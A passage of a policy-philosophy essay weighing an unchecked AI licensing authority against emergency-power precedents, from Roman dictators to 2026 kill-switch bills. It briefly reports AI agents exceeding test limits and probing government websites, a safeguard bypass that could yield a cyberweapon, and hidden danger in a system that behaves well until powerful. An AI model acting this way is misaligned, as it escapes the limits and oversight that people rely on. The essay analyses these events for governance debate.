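The four facts that matter for the authority also matter for executions. Murder is a real danger, but a steady number of murders each year is hard to describe as a catastrophe that ordinary policing cannot address. It is doubtful that executions reduce the number. Steiker calls the studies "highly suspect", and Death Penalty Information Center's *Experts from both sides say data does not support a deterrent effect* describes an article in which Sunstein and the economist Justin Wolfers complained that two Supreme Court justices had misread their work to support opposite conclusions. Even if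 executions deter, long prison sentences might deter as well. Executions also add a danger, because courts sometimes convict innocent people. Proof of deterrence would establish only one of the four facts, that the policy reduces the harm.

Supporters of the example authority could copy Sunstein and Vermeule's argument and say that a government is responsible for an extinction it could have prevented. Steiker's distinction between purposeful killing and failing to prevent murders is a weaker reply here, because a threshold deontologist already believes that failing to prevent a large enough harm can be worse than purposely doing wrong. Extinction is a far larger harm than any number of murders that executions might deter, so she has to rely more on the facts.

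### One AI project or several

No single body has yet controlled all of the world's most advanced AI, so the evidence on whether central control would reduce the danger is mostly arguments about incentives. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research group calls a rough note, considers merging all Western efforts to build AGI into one project.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. But teams inside one project could still compete, and competition between companies sometimes makes AI safer, because they look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. Governments could also curb the worst effects of the race by regulating the companies instead of merging them.

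The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before AI becomes dangerous. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, which would shorten that lead. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause. A single project would have fewer computer systems to protect from thieves, but it would attract more determined thieves. Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad, and guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

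The example authority would license AI projects rather than build AI itself, so only some of this applies to it. It would not hold a single set of valuable models that thieves could steal, and it could allow several companies to compete. If it required every licensed company to meet the same safety standard, it might reduce racing without losing the benefits of competition. But a regulator that answered to courts might do the same, so this argument supports licensing more than unchecked power.

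Forethought's worry about power does apply to the authority. Competing companies have to offer others access to their systems or lose business. The checks on a single project would be policies that its leaders could reverse, and Forethought asks what would make a project with vast power obey those checks. It also points out that a single project leaves fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The authority would leave people with that expertise in the companies, but they would need its permission to work.

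Other Forethought work is more favorable to central control. *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence, although it raises concerns about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. *AGI and World Government* explains why there might be domination without such a project too. If AI begins to improve itself very fast, the first project to build AGI may become able to decide what happens to everybody else. It could give its power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice. How likely a project is to gain such power depends on how fast progress is and how few projects share in it.

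So people who refuse the authority may get a private master instead, which weakens their case even if nobody dies. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, still allows that several competing developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. But supporters of the authority must also show that developers would fail to coordinate even under laws that courts enforced.

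### Resilience and the cost of watching chips

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adapt. They oppose central control of powerful AI. Policies that try to keep it in a few hands are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI spreads, and they create single points of failure because everyone comes to depend on a few suppliers.

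Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. They favour measures such as AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Hardly any of these would give anyone power over others, so if they worked nearly as well as the authority, the constraint would forbid the authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends on how disasters would happen. Better defences could stop a cyberattack from turning into something worse, but they would not help if a system could go from seeming safe to killing everyone before people could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely, so their disagreement with the authority's supporters is largely about whether the danger is real. Someone who already believes in a sudden catastrophe has little reason to accept resilience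 as a substitute for the authority.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI chips are well suited to regulation, partly because very few companies make them. But they warn that badly designed controls could invade people's privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. They propose exempting small-scale computing from the controls and reviewing them regularly.

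These safeguards would make the controls less dominating, so the paper is better evidence for a limited inspectorate than for the example authority. The safeguards may also be temporary, because inspectors would have to extend their inspections if programmers learned to train equally capable models on fewer chips. The authority's supporters can argue that a body with wide discretion would adapt faster, while its opponents can argue that the same discretion would give it access to everyone's computers.

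### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is some of the best evidence that the danger is real, because it counts strongly against the claim that AI systems stay within the limits people set for them. The attack makes it more plausible that a far more capable system would also exceed its limits, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

The attack is weaker evidence that the authority would help. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, whereas the authority would license and inspect large training runs. The authority's inspectors might have demanded a more secure test environment, but inspectors who answered to a court might have demanded one too.

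OpenAI's response is also evidence about whether milder measures can work. The company announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, and that it would resume only once it was confident it had more safeguards. So a leading company can pause training without an unchecked authority to compel it. But OpenAI decided when to pause and what counted as safe enough to resume, and its competitors did not have to pause too. The pauses do not show that companies would halt for years, or that they would obey a regulator's order to halt.

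People on each side can fit such events into what they already believe. Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* predicts that if an AI system malfunctioned and killed a few people, those who profit from AI might describe it as a technical fault that engineers can fix. It also warns that there may be no serious accident before it is too late, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need to. A year without accidents is therefore only weak evidence of safety. Someone who accepts that has to avoid treating accidents as evidence that AI is dangerous and their absence as evidence that it is hiding the danger, because then every possible event would support the authority.

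### Stating the threshold beforehand

Evidence is only useful if people let it change their answer, and a threshold makes it easy for them to keep the answer they started with. An opponent of the authority might set T at 10 million lives, see good evidence that the authority would avert 80 million expected deaths, and decide that T should have been a billion. A supporter who also started at 10 million might see evidence that it would avert only 800,000 and decide that half a million was enough. Nobody has explained why a threshold should be one number rather than another, so neither could prove the other wrong. They could also keep T and change how they count, with the opponent switching from the arithmetic mean of the forecasts to the geometric mean, or the supporter starting to include future generations.

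The remedy is for both sides to say in advance what would persuade them. An opponent might agree to accept the authority if forecasters approved by both sides give a median estimate that it would avert over 10 million more expected deaths than a court-supervised inspection agency would. She might also agree to count two years of large developers defying the courts as evidence that the agency had failed. A supporter might say he would settle for the agency if developers obeyed its orders to stop dangerous runs.

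It isn't obvious why either of them should feel bound by what they wrote. Moore denies that people can create obligations for themselves merely by deciding something. He thinks an earlier decision gives a person reason to believe it was right if she was better placed to judge when she made it. Ulysses knew he would judge worse once he could hear the Sirens, so he decided beforehand. Someone who sets a threshold before seeing the evidence is better placed in one respect, because she doesn't yet know which conclusion it will support. If she learns more later, she should be free to revise the threshold. A fair check is whether she would have made the same revision if the evidence had pointed the other way.

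Publishing a threshold also gives those who want the authority a reason to let the danger grow until it reaches T. Cappelen and colleagues suggested that preventing small AI accidents might make a ban less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely in order to win support for a ban. They propose allowing AI to replace workers quickly so that labour movements turn against it, though they grant that this is ethically dubious too. Anyone who deliberately lets a danger grow to justify the authority acts like the police who lured a man towards the bomb to get permission for torture. Both sides could agree in advance not to count such dangers towards T.

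Some people cannot name any evidence that would change their answer. An opponent who can't is an absolutist about domination, and forecasts of extinction are irrelevant to her. A supporter who can't wants the authority for some reason other than the danger from AI, and he needs to say what it is.

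## Who declares the threshold crossed, and for how long

Even if everyone accepted the same threshold, somebody would have to decide when a danger had reached it. Suppose a charter puts the example authority under the courts but lets it ignore them whenever it finds that more than 10 million expected deaths are at stake. The courts can then overrule it only until it chooses to make that finding. Even if the authority never uses the clause, the people under it are in much the same position as the slaves of a kind master.

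### The power to declare an emergency

A moral theory can make a constraint give way when the danger really exceeds the threshold, but an institution has to rely on somebody's judgement that it does. The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", and he thought that liberal constitutions could disguise this power but not remove it. If he was right, every state with an emergency clause has a master, and a republican who accepts a catastrophe clause has given up the ban on domination.

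Republican theorists can reply that no single body has to hold all the power. One body can declare the emergency, another can choose the measures, and a third can strike them down. A court that can cancel an emergency order, but can't declare an emergency or command the police, does not become a master just because it has the last word on one question.

Dividing the power also makes declarations more reliable. Suppose that real emergencies occur in five years out of every hundred, and that officials spot all of them but also raise a false alarm in one of every ten quiet years. They will declare about fourteen or fifteen emergencies a century, and roughly two-thirds will be false. If a second body must confirm each declaration, and it independently makes the wrong decision one time in ten, false alarms fall to about one a century and more than four in five confirmed emergencies are real. But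 the second body also rejects one real emergency in ten, which could be fatal if the emergency threatens extinction. Many emergency schemes therefore let officials act first and face review soon afterwards.

### Dictators for six months

The Roman republic sometimes gave one man exceptional power, and for a long time the men who received it gave it up. When the Senate judged that a danger was grave enough, it asked a consul, one of the two elected heads of government, to name a dictator. The dictator held office until he had finished his task, or for six months at most. According to Livy, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

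Machiavelli defends the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy*. Republics act slowly because their officials need one another's agreement, so a republic with no lawful way to act fast must either keep its laws and perish or break them. Even when breaking them does good, he argues, it sets an example that people will later follow for bad ends. The dictator could punish without appeal, but he had a single task and a short term, and he could not abolish the Senate or change the constitution.

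Machiavelli contrasts the dictators with the ten men whom the Romans elected in 451 BC to write a code of laws. The ten also had a fixed term, but the Romans had suspended the consuls and tribunes, so nobody remained in office to restrain them, and they became tyrants. A time limit therefore needs someone with the power to enforce it. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title of dictator without the six-month limit. Machiavelli blames long military commands, which made soldiers loyal to their generals, rather than the title, because men with that much power would have found another one.

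A Roman dictator appointed to fight a war could tell that his task was done when the enemy withdrew. Officials who halt AI training have no comparable sign, because six months without a catastrophe could mean that the halt worked or that the danger never existed. If the halt has a fixed end date, developers can keep their chips and staff ready and resume training the day after it ends. Officials could renew the halt, but if they can do so on their own authority, the fixed term does not limit their power.

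### How near and how grave

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a government may deliberately kill civilians to avoid defeat only in a "supreme emergency," a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, as a Nazi victory was. Walzer thinks Britain may have met both conditions when it stood nearly alone and bombers were its only means of striking at Germany. But the raids continued and grew after the danger of defeat had passed, and he judges that most of the German civilians they killed died without this justification.

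Extinction easily meets Walzer's condition that the danger be grave. Imminence is much harder to judge, because a dangerous AI system might look safe until it was too late to stop it. Officials could instead ask how close they are to the last moment when anyone could prevent the disaster. If a worldwide halt takes three years to organise, and a company might build the dangerous system in three years, they would need to act now, even though the disaster is not close. This test is sensible, but it removes much of the protection that Walzer's imminence condition gave, because anyone can claim that the last chance is near, and others could not check the claim until it was too late to matter.

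Walzer also holds that leaders who break the rule in a supreme emergency do what they should but are still guilty. He notes that after the war Britain did not honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, as it honoured other commanders, and he sees this as the country distancing itself from the bombing. The legal scholar Oren Gross bases a procedure on a similar idea in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Officials facing a catastrophe may break the law if they admit it openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse or punish them. This avoids giving anyone a legal power to declare exceptions. But the public can only hold to account officials it can still remove, so the procedure would fail with the example authority.

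### Emergencies in human-rights law

Human-rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, a step lawyers call derogation. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must proclaim it officially and notify the other parties. The government's measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule.

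Both treaties also list rights that no emergency can suspend, including the prohibitions on torture and slavery. International law therefore takes an absolutist position on slavery, the worst form of domination, while allowing governments to restrict many lesser freedoms. The example authority is far from slavery, but the lists are a precedent for a catastrophe clause that states in advance what it will never permit.

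Courts have tested these rules, most famously in the Belmarsh case. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial when it could not deport them. In December 2004, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight judges to one. Of the eight, only Lord Hoffmann denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. The other seven accepted the government's judgement on that, some with misgivings, and objected instead to the detention power.

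They applied the legal test of proportionality, which asks whether a measure serves an important enough aim, helps to achieve it, and goes no further than necessary. Detention failed the test because the government left British suspects free, though they could be just as dangerous. It also let foreign suspects leave prison if another country would take them, which made little sense if they would still be dangerous abroad. The ruling did not free anyone, because British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but can't strike it down. Parliament replaced the detention power three months later.

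Belmarsh suggests that courts are better at reviewing emergency measures than at judging whether an emergency exists. The judges deferred to ministers on whether the nation was in danger, which is partly a political forecast. They would probably defer even more on extinction, where experts disagree widely. But judges could ask whether an order fits the danger officials describe, and they could strike down a rule that banned training abroad while allowing the founders' own companies to continue.

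The case also shows how the risk of extinction strains the rules on time and secrecy. When the European Court of Human Rights considered the same detentions in 2009, it said that a state need not wait for disaster to strike before acting, and that its own case law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. That helps a government facing a slow danger, but also one that wants an emergency to last forever. A lower tribunal had seen secret evidence about the terrorist threat, but the Law Lords decided without reading it. Evidence about AI could be as sensitive, because explaining how a system might help to make a weapon could help someone to make one. Britain lets security-cleared lawyers challenge secret evidence on a detainee's behalf, but they usually cannot discuss it with the detainee.

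### Renewal by growing majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to extend over time. A president could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. The opposition would control the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government would compensate people it detained by mistake.

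Requiring ever larger majorities to extend an emergency is a better answer to the self-declared emergency than a fixed term, because the people who hold the power need more and more support from people who don't. The rule suits attacks, since the danger usually fades afterward along with the panic. The danger from AI may instead grow as systems improve, while the public gets used to them. By the seventh or eighth month, slightly more than a fifth of the legislature could end a halt that everybody else thought necessary for survival. If the 193 members of the United Nations voted on an AI emergency under the same rule, 39 of them could end it, and some might do so because their own companies wanted to train the forbidden systems.

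The remedy is to separate the ban from the discretionary power. A ban on training above a published amount of computing power does not require an emergency. States can pass it as ordinary law, let courts enforce it, and keep it for as long as they like, as they do with chemical weapons. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Such a ban need not give anyone permanent arbitrary power. The requirement of growing majorities would apply only to officials' discretionary decisions, such as stopping a training run that no published rule forbids.

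### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously discussed putting a technology that threatened civilisation under a single world body. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all atomic activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

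The plan adapted a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen that spring. Their report proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries rather than relying on punishment. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions while other countries still had time to respond and plants of their own. This would have checked the members, and partly the authority too, since no country could have captured all the authority's plants at once.

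The Soviet Union proposed instead that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls later. Its leaders did not want to lose their veto or admit inspectors, and they expected the United States and its allies to have a majority on any control body. The American plan would also have let the United States, the only country with the bomb, keep it until Washington was satisfied with the controls. Stalin wanted his own bomb in any case, and his scientists were already working on one. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

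Historians still argue over whether either side was sincere, but even sincere governments would have struggled to settle the dispute over sequence. Whoever decided when the controls were good enough would have had power over everyone else in the meantime. An AI treaty would have the same problem if the leading country kept its most advanced systems until it was satisfied with the inspections.

The plan's failure also counts a little against the claim that only central control can prevent extinction. Governments later settled for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and for inspectors who do not own the facilities they inspect, and humanity has survived. This evidence is weak because only survivors could look back on it, and the world may have been lucky. Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect guide to AI because they need rare materials and do not improve themselves.

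### Rewriting the charter

The founders of the example authority could draw on these precedents to reduce its power without removing its ability to act. A panel of scientists whom the authority does not appoint could decide whether the danger had passed a threshold the founders set in advance. The authority could then halt a particular run at once, for up to thirty days. Any extension would need a vote of the member states, with a larger majority each time. The charter could rule out detention, censorship and general surveillance even in an emergency. A court with security-cleared lawyers could review every order, including secret ones, and hear complaints from developers and anyone else an order harmed, such as a hospital that had lost its computer services.

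The sliding scale shows why the thirty days matter. With a multiple of 100, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justified domination only if it was less than 0.01 percent as bad as being killed. Suppose that forty years under the authority's discretion would be 4 percent as bad as being killed, which is 400 times the limit. If the wrong is proportional to time, thirty days would be about 0.008 percent as bad, just within the limit. This calculation assumes that thirty days are enough to achieve the whole one-point cut, which may be too optimistic. It also assumes that the authority's discretion ends after thirty days. If the authority could simply order another thirty, people would be under its discretion all the time.

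A body with all these checks resembles the inspection agency much more than the example authority. Officials would then need the threshold to justify only the short period in which they act before anyone can overrule them. Supporters may object that member states would vote too slowly or lift a halt for selfish reasons. They may be right, but setting a threshold of expected deaths can't settle whether member states would do so.

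Breaking the constraint, even for thirty days, would still leave a moral residue. People usually discuss this residue as an apology or a payment owed to a known victim. A company whose training run the authority halted could be paid for the delay, but payment should not depend on proof that the run was harmless, because we may never find out what it would have done. The millions of others who lived under the unchecked power lost little money, but they are owed the return of the normal checks on the promised date, a public account of the reasons, and the release of secret records once it is safe. Officials should also have to answer personally for what they did, even when they were right to do it, as Walzer's view implies. An authority that nobody can remove could therefore refuse to provide the most important part of what it owes.

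### Shutdown powers in late 2026

The US government has already used emergency powers over AI. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

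The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports the government's position through David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but no neutral body examined either account before the order took effect. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department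 relaxed the controls after about two weeks of talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The legal basis was doubtful too. The department used a private letter to impose an export licence requirement on a company, a method that Just Security says it has used fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet it covered foreigners of every nationality. Sending a question to a model and receiving an answer may not count as an export either.

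The order would probably also have failed the Belmarsh test, which does not bind American courts, because an American could have misused the bypass as easily as a foreigner. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan to restrict other models with similar abilities. Officials could reply that export law gave them power only over foreign access, and that in practice the order stopped everyone. But then they chose the measure for the power it gave them, whether or not it fitted the danger. For eighteen days, the same department declared the danger, chose the response and decided when it was over.

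Lawmakers have proposed more explicit powers, some with better safeguards.

| Power | Status | Who decides | When officials may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter of June 2026 | Used, then relaxed | Commerce Department | No published standard |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Still in a House committee in late November | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting other officials | After a listed incident, such as an AI system resisting shutdown |
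| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July | Commerce secretary | When a company's actions create an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| British government's AI clause | Amendment to a cybersecurity bill, proposed in October | Ministers | Broad discretion to inspect and test |

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, orders under the act would have to be proportionate, and officials could limit access or computing power before shutting a model down. Possible triggers include ten deaths or 100 million dollars of damage from unintended AI behaviour. Relying on observed incidents avoids much of the dispute about forecasts and makes it harder for officials to invent an emergency, but it does not help against a system that hides the danger. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a more immediate gap. The bill excludes incidents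 during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, even though the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it began in a test of an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger resembles Walzer's two conditions and, like them, works poorly for dangers that nobody can foresee. WLRN reports that the bill would also let the government license independent organisations to assess companies' practices. Those assessments could give courts and legislators a way to check an official's claim.

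In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the proposed power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The June order gives this claim some support, but it was an improvised use of export law, whereas the bill would define when officials may act. A proposal in War on the Rocks would create an AI security review agency by statute, because the current tools are opaque and open to political influence. Anthropic also says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

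Britain, by contrast, declined to create a power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Some members of both houses of Parliament wanted one, and its supporters in the Lords described it as a "democratically accountable" last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government refused in September because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The same reasoning is the best argument for an international body, which was the Baruch Plan's starting point.

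In October, the government proposed its own clause. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would probably have only one day to scrutinise it. However, Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and consultation with industry would follow. Inspection is also a much smaller power than shutdown. Still, if ministers get a broad power before its limits are set, people have to rely on them to write the limits later.

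None of these powers matches the example authority. Each belongs to a national government that voters can replace, and courts can review much of what that government does. But Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

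Some critics think that talk of extinction concentrates power even if nobody declares an emergency. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that a small, unrepresentative group dominates research on existential risk, and that giving a tiny minority special influence over humanity's fate is itself very risky. They use the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. Their example is Bostrom's scheme for worldwide surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over.

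Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) claim that the story of catastrophic AI already shifts power and locks in political choices. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered the power of large technology companies. A company that warns of disaster from AI may gain if the warning persuades governments that only a few trusted companies should build AI.

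The reply is that who gains from a warning does not show whether it is true. Fire-alarm companies profit from the fear of fires, but fires are still a real danger. The examples of political influence that Bareis and colleagues give are also fairly mild. One is a Californian bill, rejected by the governor, that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large companies liable for harm. It would mostly have regulated powerful companies.

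Denying the danger can also protect concentrated power, since it leaves companies free to impose risks on everyone else. Governments don't need to believe AI could cause extinction to take emergency powers. The June order cited national security and was based on a cybersecurity flaw. WLRN reports that three months later, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

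But the critics are right to worry about who defines catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that nearly everyone agrees extinction is bad, but people disagree deeply about what would count as destroying humanity's "potential", the other half of Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. If officials could declare an emergency whenever they thought humanity's potential was in danger, they could do so to prevent almost any future they disliked, such as one with slower technological progress. A clause limited to extinction would give them less discretion, but it would also leave out some real disasters, including a permanent tyranny. The people who could invoke it must therefore not be those who might become tyrants.
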